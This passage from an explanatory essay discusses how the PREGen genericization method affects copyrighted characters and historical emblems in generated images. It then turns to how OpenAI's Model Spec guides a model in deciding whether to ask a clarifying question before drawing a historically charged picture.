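| Playground v2.5 | description | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PixArt-α | description | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SDXL | description | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When prompts named the character, ordinary rewriting removed most of the characters, and PREGen more than halved the number left. Because few were left, the extra gain was between one and three characters out of 50. When prompts described the character instead, the two methods differed by at most 1.3.

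The pictures still showed the right general kind of thing, such as a cartoon mouse, with scores between 0.72 and 0.79 for both methods. On a stricter measure, which compares the picture with the user's full prompt, PREGen seems to do worse than ordinary rewriting. PREGen also makes 20 pictures for each one it delivers.

The method works badly for the soldier because it always favours the majority. Suppose 14 of 20 otherwise identical pictures show the emblem and 6 don't. Each picture with the emblem differs from 6 of the others, while each one without it differs from 14, so the program will pick a picture with the emblem. If the generator shows the emblem 60 per cent of the time, choosing the most typical of 20 pictures raises this to about 81 per cent. If it shows the emblem 36 per cent of the time, the share falls to about 10 per cent. Genericization is therefore another form of sharpening,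 and it would remove a charged detail only where a minority of the pictures already showed it.

Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "Italian plumber" seems so strongly associated with Mario that picking the most typical picture can be counterproductive. They also warn that genericization could reinforce biases about groups of people or cultures.

A developer could keep the emblem out by adding "swastika" to the negative prompt, but the picture might then be inaccurate, because millions of German uniforms carried the eagle and swastika. Removing Mario's red cap from a picture of a plumber doesn't cause this problem, because the cap belongs to one fictional character. Copyright law gives little or no protection to elements that are standard for a type of scene, so a generic picture can safely keep them. In a historical picture, some of those standard elements are charged, but leaving them out would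 make the picture less accurate.

Staying general should work better for depicting people. "A 1930s leader speaking to a huge crowd" does not require Hitler, so an invented politician would satisfy the prompt without introducing inaccuracies. It could also work for a soldier if the system first discarded every inaccurate picture and then chose one where a coat or the viewing angle hides the emblem. Nobody seems to have tested either approach.

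### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) put guidelines at the lowest of five levels of authority, below instructions from developers and users. So a company that makes a classroom app could tell the model to ask about every historical picture, or never to ask.

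The October 2025 version came closer to the decision rule. In a passage on misunderstood tasks, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions "as appropriate". Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. A picture of a soldier is usually easier to correct than lost files, at least before it is printed.

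OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what someone wants.

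Context can make a guess safe enough that the model doesn't need to ask. If the emblem guess is right 90 per cent of the time and a mistake carries a loss of 10, the expected loss is 1 and the model should ask. If the user has just said that the picture is for a museum panel about army uniforms, the guess might be right 98 per cent of the time. The expected loss then falls to 0.2, and the model should draw the tunic with the correct emblem without asking. A memory from last month is weaker evidence, because someone who once asked about Wehrmacht insignia may now want a picture for a grandfather's birthday.

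None of this guidance specifies how large a loss justifies a question, so "as appropriate" leaves the hardest judgment to the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The soldier prompt would be a better example, because a model could reasonably either ask what the picture is for or draw an overcoat and explain the choice.
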